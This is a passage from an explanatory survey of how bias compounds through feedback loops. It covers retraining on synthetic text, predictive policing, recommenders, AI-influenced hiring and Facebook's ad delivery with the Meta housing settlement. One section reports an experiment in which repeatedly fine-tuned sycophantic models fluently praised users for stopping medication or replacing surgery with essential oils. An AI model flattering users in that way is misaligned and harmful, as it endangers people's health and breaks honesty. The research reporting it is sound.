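The control, which used only human text, is the best evidence that synthetic text widened the gap. The gap did not grow in the control, but it rose from 13.2 to 19.4 in the seeded condition.

The order of events is less clear. After one seeded round, the gap had widened by 2.7 points and general knowledge had hardly changed, as the fairness-collapse account predicts. But the gap grew most in round four, after the MMLU score had fallen by more than 6 points. The control's score fell almost as much, so most of the decline in the seeded condition probably came from repeated training on a narrow set of biographies. MMLU is therefore a poor indicator of when collapse due to synthetic data began.

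Proskurina and colleagues also report that perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, improved as bias grew. However, they measured it on each round's own training data. A model can usually predict text written by a similar model easily, so this improvement does not show that the model still performed well.

Other measures of bias did not agree with one another. The model's preference for stereotyped sentences about gender in CrowS-Pairs rose from 57.8% to 61.3% after one seeded round, but ended at 55.6%. The score on another test, which compares the probabilities of stereotypes about different gender identities, doubled from 0.51 to 1.02. In the few-shot condition, the opportunity gap returned almost to its starting point, but the model's MMLU score had by then fallen to about chance. A model that gives everyone the same answer has no gap between men and women, so this return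 is little evidence of fairness.

A few professions also strongly influence the result. In the final seeded round, attorneys, nurses and pastors accounted for 57% of the sum of squared differences. The gap for nurses, in favour of women, grew from 9 to 43 points, while the gap for fashion models changed direction between the last two rounds. The study gives no margins of error, so small changes from round to round may be noise.

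The version that restarted each time supports the fairness-collapse claim better than the recursive one, because its bias increased while the model could still do its task. With few-shot biographies, its gap rose from 13.2 to 18.9, while its accuracy at identifying professions rose slightly, from 80.1% to 81.8%. Its MMLU score fell, but only to 37.3%.

### Repeated fine-tuning often changes nothing

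In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) found far less amplification. (An operation is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect.) They trained models to show one of seven traits, among them sycophancy, superstitious optimism, contempt for humanity and pessimism about Nvidia's shares. They then trained a series of models on their predecessors' outputs. Another language model rated the trait's strength from 1 to 100. The researchers counted a run as amplification if the rating in the fourth cycle or later was at least 15 points above that of the first model with the trait.

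In one set of experiments, the models wrote free-form documents to imitate, on a small scale, pre-training on web text. Each cycle restarted from the original model, so a trait could pass from one generation to the next only through the synthetic documents. Only 12 of 270 trials showed amplification. In most of the others, the trait stayed level or faded.

Chat-style fine-tuning gave similar results. In one case, superstitious optimism grew when the researchers started with 24 examples, but faded almost to nothing by the sixth cycle when they started with 26. They also tried to reproduce the cases of growth with new random seeds. Growth recurred in 43 of 170 attempts that reused the original model with the trait, but in only 1 of 170 attempts that retrained that model as well.

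Random drift may explain some of this. Amplification often appeared when each cycle used only 30 or 40 examples, and in the document experiments it could disappear at 50. With 250 or 1,000 chat examples per cycle, one trait stayed roughly constant. This pattern is consistent with faithful sampling, as in the doctor example, where results drift with small samples and hardly change with large ones. Selecting the highest rating in later cycles will also pick out the runs that happened to drift upwards.

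DPO was the exception. In each cycle, Roe and colleagues used the latest model's answers as the preferred ones and the original model's as the rejected ones, and continued training from the latest model. Two traits, superstitious optimism and a mystical, effusive tone, grew across a wide range of settings and became extreme in some runs. This setup rewards each model for moving further from the original, whereas imitation gives it a fixed target, and each cycle starts from where the previous one ended.

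When every cycle restarted from the original model, the growth occurred in only one configuration and stopped after the second cycle. This suggests that continual updating causes much of the growth, at least when the preferences always point the same way. A chatbot that a company keeps updating on user ratings could meet both conditions.

Roe and colleagues regard loss of coherence as a natural defence against amplification. Some of their "lucky" models ended up writing almost nothing but emojis, which any developer would notice. The defence is weaker for other traits. Models trained by DPO stayed fairly coherent, although their sentences became very short. Some sycophantic models stayed fluent while praising users for stopping their medication or replacing surgery with essential oils.

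### Why the experiments disagree

The two 2026 studies measure different things. A gap between men and women in a test about professions is a bias in the sense used here, but an optimistic tone is not, because it does not have to involve any group. Slow growth over a few cycles would also fall below Roe and colleagues' threshold of 15 points.

The starting model may matter too. *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution* treats training on model outputs like the transmission of human culture, in which each learner's existing tendencies influence what they pass on. According to Roe and colleagues' summary, the paper proves that, under its theoretical assumptions, repeated training amplifies a tendency already present in the model.

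That could happen without any sharpening. Suppose the share of doctors each new model portrays as men is a weighted average of the share in its training data (90%) and the model's own initial leaning (10%). If the initial leaning is 80% men, a share of 60% rises to 62%, then 63.8%, and gradually approaches 80%. If the initial leaning is 50%, the share falls toward 50%.

This would help explain why the implanted traits faded, since the original model mostly lacked them and every restart returned to that model. It explains the biography results less well. Before training on any biographies, Qwen2.5-0.5B had an opportunity gap of 10.3 points, lower than the 13.2 at the start of the synthetic rounds, yet restarting from an earlier model still led to a wider gap.

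In *Bias Amplification*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) repeatedly trained GPT-2 on its own outputs and tested it with a benchmark built from US political news. The model became more politically skewed with each cycle, especially to the right. The experiment again measured slant in the text rather than bias between groups.

The team's conclusion changed, so it is uncertain whether more human data would have prevented the shift. In the first version, from October 2024, Wang and colleagues reported that two remedies they called preservation and accumulation effectively reduced both bias amplification and model collapse. Holistic AI, the company where some of them work, says in a later summary that neither these remedies nor deliberate overfitting stopped the bias from growing, even when collapse was under control. The later result agrees with the doctor example in that keeping human data can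 preserve a model's quality without preventing bias from rising to a new level.

### When people choose what the next model sees

Synthetic data rarely goes into training unfiltered. People keep the outputs they like, and this selection can change the bias even if the model samples faithfully. Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, use a standard formula for such choices. If a person sees several outputs and r is the value they place on each, then:

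chance of choosing an output = e^r for that output / sum of e^r for all the outputs shown

Suppose users see two stories about doctors at a time and, when one doctor is a man and the other a woman, choose the man 60% of the time. If 60% of the model's doctors are men, 36% of pairs contain two men and 48% contain one of each. The share of men among the chosen stories is then 36% + 0.6 × 48% = 64.8%. If each new model learns only from the stories chosen in the previous round, the share rises to 69.4% in the second round and passes 90% by the ninth. Even a mild preference can therefore compound if it is consistent. If users chose the woman 60% of the time, the share of men would fall instead.

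Curation can make a model more popular and more biased at once. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a single model trained on its own curated outputs moves towards whatever gives its curators the highest average reward. If most curators share a preference, that reward is a poor measure of how the outputs treat a minority.

When models train on each other's outputs, even the benefit to the curators is uncertain. Zhang and colleagues analysed two models that train partly in this way, such as one that captions pictures and one that draws pictures from captions. They proved that both models stabilise if each round of training includes enough real data. Yet giving one model more curated data could help it, have little effect or make its outputs less satisfactory to its own users. Curation changes the first model's outputs, which change the second model, whose outputs are then used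 to train the first.

The proof requires a loss with a single minimum. Large neural networks do not have one, although the researchers' experiments showed the same reversals. "Settling down" means only that the models stop changing. In the doctor example, when a fifth of the data is human, the model settles with men as 85% of its doctors.

Models now select some training data themselves. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) describes systems that generate candidate training data, rank it and keep the best. It also describes FineWeb-Edu, a web-text collection whose filter was trained on a language model's ratings of educational value. If such ratings favour one dialect or point of view even slightly, repeated filtering could have the same effect as the users' mild preference for male doctors.

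### Which conditions make bias grow?

Sharpening, meaning any method that favours likely outputs more than their probabilities warrant, has the clearest support as a cause of compounding bias. The arithmetic behind it is simple, and Taori and Hashimoto found that repetitive text grew much more with beam search than with sampling. Selection can also compound bias in a model that samples faithfully, if the choices keep favouring the same side. For bias between groups, the evidence for this is mostly theoretical.

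Bias is more likely to grow when a model is updated continually, because nothing returns it to its starting point. Roe and colleagues show this most clearly, but only for traits and with preferences that never changed direction. Bias can also grow without continual updating, since the gap in the biographies widened even when training restarted each time.

The other causes can increase bias further when there is little fresh human data. More human data lowers the level at which bias settles, but the gain is small if the model nearly always picks the more likely answer, as the imSitu results suggest. The human data must also remain independent of the models. If people start to write like chatbots, or a badly served group stops contributing, even the fresh data will have changed.

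Large language models meet these conditions only in part. Developers can pre-train new models from scratch and keep older human text in the training data, which should limit compounding. But much of the machine-written text online comes from models whose post-training has already narrowed their answers, and people have chosen which of those answers to publish. The experiments so far are too small to show which influence is stronger in a full-sized training run.

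## How do a deployed system's decisions skew the data it learns from next?

A deployed system can skew its later training data by affecting where people look for information, who keeps using the system, and what people want or believe. Bias grows when each round of use and retraining enlarges the distortion from the last, but it stays level or shrinks when enough of the data comes from outside this loop. The theory is fairly solid, but most of the evidence comes from simulations and laboratory experiments rather than systems in everyday use.

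A deployed system's decisions change what people do, and the next model learns from records of that behavior. Unlike training on synthetic text, this process doesn't require a model to generate any of the data.

### Patrols and the records they create

Crime records, like the arrest data behind COMPAS, come disproportionately from heavily patrolled areas. Kristian Lum and William Isaac tested how crime-prediction software would use such records by giving a real algorithm the drug crimes recorded by police in Oakland, California. According to Lum's summary for the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* (2016), the algorithm would have sent officers almost exclusively to low-income, minority neighbourhoods, although estimates from public health data suggested that drug use was much more widespread.

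The algorithm came from PredPol, a commercial program. Its method grew out of work on predicting seismic activity after earthquakes, according to Science News' *Data-driven crime prediction fails to erase human bias*. The Markup (2021) reports that PredPol has defended the program by pointing out that it uses no data on race. In a segregated city, however, location reveals a good deal about race.

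Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, showed mathematically how such a system can run away. They imagined an urn of coloured balls, each standing for a recorded crime in district A or district B. Suppose a patrol finds a crime 10% of the time in A and 11% of the time in B. Each day has three steps:

1. The department draws a ball at random, sends its one officer to that district, and puts the ball back.
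2. The officer either finds a crime there or doesn't.
3. If the officer finds one, the department adds a ball for that district. Nobody records anything in the other district.

The goal is to divide patrols in proportion to crime, which means 47.6% for A and 52.4% for B. If patrols start out even, 1,000 days produce about 50 new records from A and 55 from B, which is the right ratio. But patrols then shift towards B, which now gains records both because it has slightly more crime and because it gets more patrols:

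new records, B to A = (11 / 10) × patrols, B to A

The new data is therefore always more lopsided than the patrols that produced it. Ensign and colleagues prove that area B eventually gets all the patrols.

That can take a very long time when the crime rates are so close and the urn keeps its old records. If the urn starts with 100 records for each district, and chance is ignored, B doesn't get two thirds of the patrols until the urn holds about 300,000 records. If patrols followed only the latest batch of records, B's share would reach 72% after ten batches and 99% after 50. Software that discards old data, as PredPol does, can therefore end up sending nearly all patrols to one district much sooner.

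If crime rates are exactly equal, the urn tends to keep its starting proportions. Oakland's two districts with the most drug records had 609 and 379 past incidents. If crime were equal from then on, the first would keep getting about 62% of the patrols, so the loop would perpetuate the old bias without amplifying it.

Ensign and colleagues correct for this by discarding some records. When an officer finds a crime, the department keeps the record with a probability equal to the other district's share of patrols. Suppose B gets 900 of 1,000 patrols, which find 99 crimes. The department keeps a tenth of those records, or 9.9 on average. The 100 patrols in A find 10 crimes, and the department keeps nine tenths of the records, or 9 on average. The kept records from B and A are in a ratio of 11 to 10, the same as the crime rates. The department could instead keep every record and give less weight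 to those from heavily patrolled districts. Neither method works for a district that nobody ever patrols.

Crimes reported by residents also help, because they don't depend on where police patrol. The table shows the long-run share of patrols for Oakland's most-recorded district when patrols are split between it and one other district. The figures for mixed data come from applying Ensign and colleagues' formula to their estimates of drug use.

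| Data the urn learns from | Against the second most-recorded district | Against a randomly chosen district |
|---|---|---|
| Share that would match estimated drug use | 56.7% | 61.0% |
| Crimes found by patrols only | 100% | 100% |
| Patrol and resident reports, weighted equally | 60% | 66% |
| Patrol records with the correction | About 57% | About 61% |

The randomly chosen district had only 7 past records, compared with 609 in the other district, although its estimated drug use was nearly two thirds as high. Ensign and colleagues stress that resident reports alone don't remove all of the error, but in these two cases the reports remove most of it.

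In simulations of PredPol itself, patrol shares fluctuated wildly from run to run, and even a large number of resident reports did not make the system reliable. With the correction, the shares fluctuated around the right values.

All these results assume that patrols and residents record crime at its true rate. If people in one district distrust the police and report less, or if officers search people more readily there, the correction will leave that bias in place. The simulations also do not show that a runaway feedback loop occurred in a real city. The Markup notes that Lum and Isaac's study did not use predictions that any police force had received, and that independent reviews are rare because the companies have not released their raw data.

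### Users who leave

A loop can also change whose data a system receives, as when non-native speakers give up on a speech-recognition product. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, describe this with a simple rule for each group:

users next round = users now × ν(loss) + newcomers

Here ν is the fraction of users who stay, which falls as the model's loss on them rises. The company retrains the model on its current users, so a shrinking group also counts for less in training.

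In one of their examples, half the users want the model to output 1 and half want −1. Each user's loss is the squared distance between the output and what they want. Trained on equal groups, the model outputs 0, and everyone has a loss of 1. If the retention rate ν is e^(−loss), 37% of each group stays.

Now suppose chance raises the first group's share to 51%. Retraining moves the output to 0.02, which reduces the first group's loss to 0.96 and raises the second's to 1.04. About 38% of the first group stays, but only 35% of the second. Even if equal numbers of newcomers join from each group, the first group makes up 51.1% of users in the next round. The imbalance grows by about a tenth per round at first, and the model eventually serves only one group.

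Hashimoto and colleagues give a general condition for this. If k groups are equal in size and have the same loss R, the balance is unstable when:

ρ > k × (1 − ν(R)) / |ν′(R)|

The left side, ρ, measures how strongly a small change in the groups' shares affects their losses after retraining. On the right, ν′, the slope of ν, measures how sharply users react to a change in loss. In the example, ρ is 4 and the right side is about 3.4, so the balance is unstable.

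The balance can be more stable when more people leave. If ν were e^(−2 × loss), only 14% of users would stay each round, and the right side would rise to 6.4, which is enough to make the balance stable. Most users would then be newcomers, who are assumed to arrive in equal numbers from both groups however the model behaves. That assumption may fail in practice, since a product's reputation also affects who tries it.

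A company could easily overlook this process. As the second group leaves, the average loss falls, because the remaining users are mostly those the model serves well.

Hashimoto and colleagues also tested autocomplete systems trained on tweets, with African-American English making up between 10% and 90% of the data. They collected 1,000 responses from online workers, who retyped tweets with one of the systems and said whether they would keep using it. They then used these answers to simulate several rounds of use and retraining.

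Retention for African-American English was about 70% with ordinary training and 85% with a method that gives extra weight to high-loss examples, without needing to know anyone's group. Retention for Standard American English fell only slightly. But the workers had not chosen the dialect they typed in, and saying they would stop using a product is different from actually stopping. People may also have no alternative to some systems, such as a poor model used by their bank or a court.

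### Predictions that change what they predict

User departure is an example of performative prediction, in which using a model changes the data it is supposed to predict. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, gives the example of a navigation app that recommends the fastest route to so many drivers that the route becomes congested. Another survey, *Performative Prediction* (2023), traces the field to a 2020 paper by Perdomo and colleagues.

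Ordinary machine learning assumes that data comes from a fixed distribution, D. In performative prediction, the distribution depends on the model's parameters, θ, and becomes D(θ). A model is performatively stable if it is already the best fit to the data that its own use produces:

θ = the parameters with the lowest average loss on D(θ)

Retraining a stable model doesn't change it, but the model can still be unfair. In the urn example, when every patrol goes to B, all the new records come from B, as the software predicts.

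Accuracy does not guarantee a good result either. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that social events can always be predicted accurately, no matter how the predictions influence them, but that such predictions are often undesirable. Suppose a bank expects people from one district to default and charges them higher interest. If the higher payments push more of them into default, the forecast will be accurate partly because the bank acted on it. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) therefore objects to searching for stable points and argues for continuous involvement by institutions instead.

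The remedy depends on what the feedback loop has changed. In the urn model, patrols distort the records but don't change crime itself, so reweighting the records is enough. The bank's decisions affect the borrowers themselves, and reweighting can't undo that effect.

### Recommendations and clicks

Recommender systems can distort both the data they collect and their users' preferences. Items near the top of a list get clicks that keep them there, and users may come to like what they see often.

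Even if tastes never change, repeated training can make people's choices too similar. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated communities of 100 users with fixed preferences. They paired each user with the one the system considered most similar, and measured the overlap between their choices:

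overlap = items both users chose / items either user chose

They compared this overlap with the overlap under an ideal recommender with complete information about everyone's preferences. When a system was trained only once, the excess overlap soon faded. When it was retrained in every round, the overlap kept growing without making users better off. Only random recommendations avoided this.

The users who benefited least from the recommendations generally had the largest excess overlap. Chaney and colleagues suggest that people with unusual tastes may bear most of the loss, because a simplified model represents their preferences poorly. In a preliminary test, weighting the data to account for past recommendations reduced the overlap and increased users' benefit.

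*Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems* (Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues, 2020) used about a million real film ratings from the website MovieLens to compare how repeated recommendations affected men and women. Women made up 28% of the users and supplied 25% of the ratings. Over 20 simulated rounds, three recommenders suggested films, simulated users accepted some of them, and the accepted films became part of their profiles. The recommendations became more concentrated on popular films and covered less of the catalogue. Women's profiles moved further than men's from their original genres, towards a mix largely determined by men's ratings.

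Two features of the simulation may exaggerate this result. The simulated users accepted films according to their position in the list, not their own tastes, so a poor recommendation was as likely to be accepted as a good one in the same position. Women also had shorter profiles, with about 144 ratings each compared with 174 for men, so adding the same number of films changed women's profiles more. Mansoury and colleagues point out that the drift is in how the system represents users' tastes and does not mean that the tastes themselves changed.

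Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, studied what happens when users' tastes change. In their simulation, a user is more likely to click on items that interest them. For many items, a click raises that interest slightly and ignoring the item lowers it. Interest tends to keep rising once it is high enough to make a click more likely than not, and to keep falling if it is below that point.

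The system showed five items at a time. Under every method except random selection, both the items shown and the user's strongest interests quickly narrowed to the same five. Systems with perfect knowledge of the user narrowed them fastest, so greater accuracy made the problem worse. Methods that sometimes tried uncertain items were slower, and even random selection eventually led to extreme interests. Continually adding new items can prevent this, because the system can then limit how often it shows any one of them. The result assumes that exposure reinforces interest, so it would not apply to people who get bored of familiar things.

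Researchers have relied on simulations partly because they lack access to working platforms, as Mansoury and colleagues say of their own study. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025), a literature review, explains that tests on a fixed dataset can detect bias, but only live or simulated use can show how a loop amplifies it.

A 2014 observational study of MovieLens, cited by Jiang and colleagues, found that the films recommended to users, and those they engaged with, became less diverse over time. This fits the simulations, but people's interests might also narrow without a recommender.

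Poor recommendations can also lead users to leave. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) argues that disadvantaged users receive progressively worse recommendations as biases accumulate, and that sparse data from these users reinforces a model's initial bias. It proposes showing people more varied items when the system's predictions of what they want are uncertain, which would improve the data and give neglected items a fairer chance.

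### People who absorb a model's bias

Many organisations have a person review a model's recommendations, which could break the loop if the reviewer's judgement were independent. Glickman and Sharot (2024) found that it often isn't, in experiments with a total of 1,401 people reported in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*.

In the first, 50 people saw groups of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Exactly half the groups were more sad. The researchers trained a neural network on these answers, then had new participants judge faces with the network's advice. The new participants always answered before seeing the network's answer, so the table shows what they had learned from earlier advice, not whether they copied it. Each later condition had 50 participants.

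| Who judged | Share judged "more sad" |
|---|---|
| First group of people | 53.1% |
| Network trained on their answers | 65.3% |
| New participants before any advice | 49.9% |
| The same participants in their last block with the network | 61.4% |
| Other participants before any advice | 50.6% |
| The same participants with advice from people (average) | 51.5% |

The share averaged 56.3% over all the blocks with the network, a large increase of 0.84 standard deviations. Advice from people had no significant effect. Part of the difference came from the label. Participants who believed that the network was another person reached only 55.3% by the last block.

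The network seems to have amplified the bias because the human answers were inconsistent. When trained on accurate labels with a 3-point bias, it reproduced the bias exactly. It classified every group of faces as sad when the labels were random but had the same bias, much as in the earlier example of the hidden cook.

A second experiment, with 120 people, shows that an algorithm's advice can also make people more accurate. Participants estimated what percentage of moving dots were travelling to the right. An algorithm that overstated the figure by 25 points raised their estimates by only about 2 points (0.28 standard deviations). An accurate algorithm reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, although the two effects were similar in relative size.

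A third experiment involved bias between social groups, which neither earlier task did. Participants chose which of six people was most likely to be a financial manager, then chose again after seeing Stable Diffusion's pictures of financial managers, 85% of which showed white men. The share of choices that went to white men rose from 32.4% to 38.2%. In a comparison group that saw abstract patterns instead, it went from 28.4% to 27.3%. The difference between the groups' changes was 0.46 standard deviations. Glickman and Sharot don't know how long such effects last.

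Hiring advice can have a much stronger immediate effect. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) had 528 people complete 1,526 screening tasks for 16 occupations. In each task, participants chose three of five candidates to interview. Two were white men, two were equally qualified Asian, Black or Hispanic men, and the fifth was an unqualified candidate included to disguise the study's purpose. The researchers simulated the AI recommendations so that they could control the bias, and they based the moderate level on tests of real language models. At that level, for example, 83.5% of recommendations for high-status jobs favoured white candidates over Black ones.

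Without advice, or with neutral advice, participants chose white and non-white candidates equally often. When the advice was moderately biased, they followed it closely, whichever group it favoured. When it was completely one-sided, they followed it about 90% of the time. Some were still influenced by recommendations they thought were poor. Taking a test of unconscious associations beforehand made participants 13% more likely to select candidates who did not fit the usual stereotype for the job.

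The participants were recruited online, had four minutes per task and would never work with the people they chose. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) quotes Aylin Caliskan, the senior author, saying that getting access to real hiring data is "almost impossible". Professional recruiters might resist the AI's biases more, although hiring experience made no detectable difference in the experiment.

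Stanford HAI's *AI hiring tools can yield racial bias and systemic rejection* describes a large dataset of recommendations from real hiring, which put Black and Asian applicants at a significant disadvantage. It also reports that 10% of people who applied for four positions screened by the same vendor were rejected for all of them. Shared software can worsen the data problem, because an applicant rejected by every employer has no job performance record that could show the model was wrong.

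Neither Glickman and Sharot nor Wilson and colleagues trained a new model on the decisions of people an AI had influenced, so the claim that bias grows over repeated rounds is still an inference.

### When do loops correct themselves?

Whether such a loop runs away depends on how much each round multiplies the existing bias. Take the earlier hypothetical firm, whose recruiters favoured men by 10 percentage points and whose tool doubled any gap in its training data. Suppose the recruiters now move a fraction w of the way from their own judgement to the tool's advice, and the firm retrains the tool on their latest decisions:

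next gap = (1 − w) × 10 + w × 2 × current gap

| Weight on the tool's advice (w) | Eventual gap in the recruiters' decisions |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 points |
| 0.2 | 13 points |
| 0.4 | 30 points |
| 0.5 or more | Grows until it reaches a natural limit |

The recruiters' own judgement limits the gap, even though it is also biased. If they copied the tool as closely as Wilson and colleagues' participants copied moderately biased advice, w would be close to 1 and their judgement would barely limit the gap. If the tool instead reduced the gap, following it closely would make the decisions more equal.

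Exploration provides independent evidence by occasionally acting against the model's current best guess. *Recommender Systems* (2023), an introduction to the subject, describes algorithms that break the loop with a controlled amount of informed randomness. An employer could similarly interview a few randomly chosen applicants whom its tool had rejected. Some of these choices will turn out badly, and random police patrols also burden residents. Jiang and colleagues' simulation shows that exploration may only slow the process when exposure itself changes what people want.

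Some feedback loops correct themselves. Once a road recommended by a navigation app becomes congested, the app receives new traffic data showing that the road is slow and sends drivers elsewhere. Predictive policing lacks this kind of correction if more patrols simply find more crime. Deterrence could provide one, but Ensign and colleagues' model leaves it out.

Users who resist a system by quietly leaving remove data that might have improved it for others like them. Those who stay and coordinate their behaviour may be able to steer what the system learns, which researchers study as algorithmic collective action. Public opposition can also end a feedback loop. According to *Five Ethical Challenges Facing Data-Driven Policing*, the Los Angeles police stopped using PredPol in 2020 after years of local resistance and national criticism. Santa Cruz banned predictive policing that June, and Oakland,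 the city in Lum and Isaac's simulation, followed in January 2021.

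## How did advertising and image tools on social media come to treat groups unequally?

Machine-learning models on social media have skewed who sees job and housing ads, and whose face appears in the preview of a photo. The skew could arise without anyone requesting it. The advertising systems predicted who would respond to each ad and favoured those people. Twitter's preview tool predicted where people would look in a picture and always chose the highest-scoring spot.

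### How an ad finds its audience

Advertisers choose who may see an ad, but the platform decides who does see it. That second part is called ad delivery. Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, describe the process on Facebook:

1. The advertiser writes the ad, sets a budget, and selects a target audience and an objective, such as views or clicks.
2. Whenever someone in that audience is online and there is space for an ad, Facebook holds an auction among the ads aimed at that person.
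3. Facebook predicts how likely the person is to respond to each ad, and combines this with the bid and a rating of the ad's quality.
4. The ad with the highest total appears on the person's screen.

Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula that Facebook's owner, Meta, uses for the total:

total value = bid × predicted response rate + ad quality

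Suppose an employer bids $10 per click and all ads are of equal quality. If Facebook predicts that 2.2% of men and 2.0% of women will click, the ad is worth 22 cents for a man and 20 cents for a woman. If the best rival ad is worth 21 cents for everyone, the job ad wins every auction for men and none for women. In practice, the value of the best rival ad varies, so the skew is milder. But the auction still exaggerates small differences because only the highest score counts, as with the rule that labelled every hidden cook a woman.

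Prices can also skew an audience, even when the predicted response is the same for each group. If other advertisers pay more to reach women, an ad with a low budget will mostly reach men. Ali and colleagues ran the same ad with daily budgets from $1 to $50. The audience was over 55% men at very low budgets and under 45% men at high ones.

This may explain the result of an earlier field test by Lambrecht and Tucker, in which an ad for careers in science and technology reached more men than women. Women were more likely to click on the ad, so the system can't have been amplifying a difference in clicks.

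### Same target, different audiences

Ali and colleagues tested the effect of an ad's content by advertising 11 kinds of job, each with five different images. All the ads ran for 24 hours with the same budget and target audience, drawn from the records of about 1.8 million voters in North Carolina, half of them white and half Black. Facebook reports the gender of an ad's audience but not its race, so the researchers took the white voters from one set of regions and the Black voters from another, and inferred viewers' race from their location.

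Ads for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90% male and 72% white. The audience was 85% female for supermarket cashier ads and 75% Black for taxi company ads. The ads targeted the same people at the same time, so neither rival advertisers nor the time of day can explain the differences.

Which housing ad looks skewed depends on the baseline. An ad for luxury rentals reached an audience that was about 27% white, and one for cheap houses to buy reached an audience that was about 49% white. A generic ad that linked to Google reached a mostly Black audience, in roughly the same proportion as the luxury ad, perhaps because more of the Black voters on the target list had Facebook accounts or were online. Compared with the generic ad, the ad for cheap houses had the unusual audience, although the luxury ad looks more skewed when compared with the target list, which was evenly split.

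Most of the skew seems to have come from Facebook's automated analysis of the images. Ali and colleagues made stereotypically masculine and feminine pictures 98% transparent, so that people saw only a white square. When they targeted all US users, men still made up about 60% of the audience for ads with masculine pictures and about 45% for ads with feminine ones. Viewers could not have reacted to pictures they couldn't see, so software must have classified the images and predicted who would be interested.

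In another test, the researchers swapped the images of a bodybuilding ad and a cosmetics ad after six and a half hours. The gender split reversed within an hour, although men's and women's click rates did not change significantly.

Facebook's ad system probably learned these associations from earlier responses to ads, but the experiments can't show whether it copied or exaggerated them. That would require knowing how many men and women would have clicked if Facebook had shown each ad to a random sample, which only the company can properly measure. The click rates of actual viewers are a poor substitute, because Facebook had picked those viewers for their predicted interest.

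### Qualifications or the platform?

Facebook could argue that ads for lumber jobs went to men because more men have done the work. US law lets employers favour people with the qualifications a job requires, but it doesn't let them favour one sex. In *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021) tested this defence with pairs of jobs that need similar qualifications at employers with different workforces. For example, anyone who can deliver pizza for Domino's can probably deliver groceries for Instacart.

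They ran both ads in each pair at the same time, targeting the same audience, and compared the share of women who saw each. They repeated every test three times on Facebook and three on LinkedIn.

| Job | Employer with fewer women | Employer with more women | Facebook trials with significant skew | LinkedIn trials with significant skew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery driver | Domino's (2%) | Instacart (over 50%) | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
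| Software engineer | Nvidia (19%) | Netflix (35%) | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Sales associate | Leith Automotive (18% in car dealerships) | Reeds Jewelers (62% in jewellery shops) | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |

On Facebook, more women saw the ad from the employer or industry that already had more women. Qualifications can't explain this, and the advertiser's objective explains only part of it. When the researchers asked Facebook to reach as many people as possible instead of finding likely applicants, the gaps shrank, but the skew was still significant in at least two of the three trials for each job.

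The LinkedIn result is good evidence against a skew as large as Facebook's, but it doesn't rule out a small one. LinkedIn doesn't report gender, so the researchers again inferred it from location, which was missing for 31% to 44% of the views in one set of trials. In one of those trials, women made up 49% of the known viewers of the Domino's ad and 54% of those of the Instacart ad, a gap too small to distinguish from chance in a sample of that size. The single significant result is also weak evidence of bias, because nine such tests would produce at least one false positive about 37% of the time even if LinkedIn had no skew at all.

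Because Facebook's skew followed the existing workforce, it looks more like an association learned from data than one the system created. The study can't show whether Facebook amplified that association, since the make-up of a company's workforce is not the data Facebook learned from. The paired design controls for qualifications but not for interest. Women may be more likely to click on an Instacart ad, and a system that rewards predicted clicks will then show it to more women, whether or not that is fair to those who would have liked the other job.

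### The US housing case

The US Department of Housing and Urban Development filed a complaint against Facebook in August 2018 and charged it with housing discrimination in March 2019. The case covered ad delivery as well as the options advertisers used to select audiences. The Justice Department sued Meta on 21 June 2022 and announced a settlement the same day.

In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), Meta denied wrongdoing but agreed to pay $115,054, the maximum penalty at the time. It also agreed to stop using a housing-ad tool that found people similar to an advertiser's existing customers, and to build what it called the Variance Reduction System.

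"Variance" here does not have its usual statistical meaning. It is the gap between the people an ad could have reached and the people it did reach:

variance = ½ × sum over groups of |eligible share − delivered share|

The shares are measured in impressions, where one impression is one appearance of an ad on someone's screen. If men account for 50% of the eligible impressions but 40% of the delivered ones, the variance is ½ × (10% + 10%) = 10%. This is the fraction of impressions that would have to move from women to men to match the eligible shares.

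While a housing ad runs, the system repeatedly measures this gap and raises or lowers the ad's bids to narrow it. It takes sex from users' profiles and estimates race from surnames and postcodes. Among ads with at least 1,000 impressions, Meta had to keep the variance at or below 10% for 91.7% of ads by sex and 81.0% by estimated race.

The system therefore limits the bias that ad delivery adds to a baseline, much like the 2017 method that kept a model's gender ratios close to those in its training data. It leaves the baseline itself unchanged. That baseline weights each eligible person by the number of ads they saw on Meta's platforms in the previous 30 days, so a group that uses the platforms less counts for less.

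Guidehouse, a consultancy proposed and paid by Meta and approved by the U.S. Department of Justice, reviewed compliance every four months. The department's public page on the case, *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*, lists five reports from June 2023 to October 2024, the last revised that December, but does not give their results. The reviews were a limited check because, according to Imana and colleagues, Guidehouse recalculated the variance from totals that Meta supplied and had no access to the internal data behind them.

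### Did the new system work?

Imana and colleagues' 2025 evaluation was the first fully independent test of the system. They placed 36 pairs of identical ads, for products such as insurance, college courses and hair care, and labelled one ad in each pair as a housing ad to switch the system on. The variance by race exceeded 10% in all 18 comparisons without the system, but with it fell below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. The variance by gender was mostly low even without the system.

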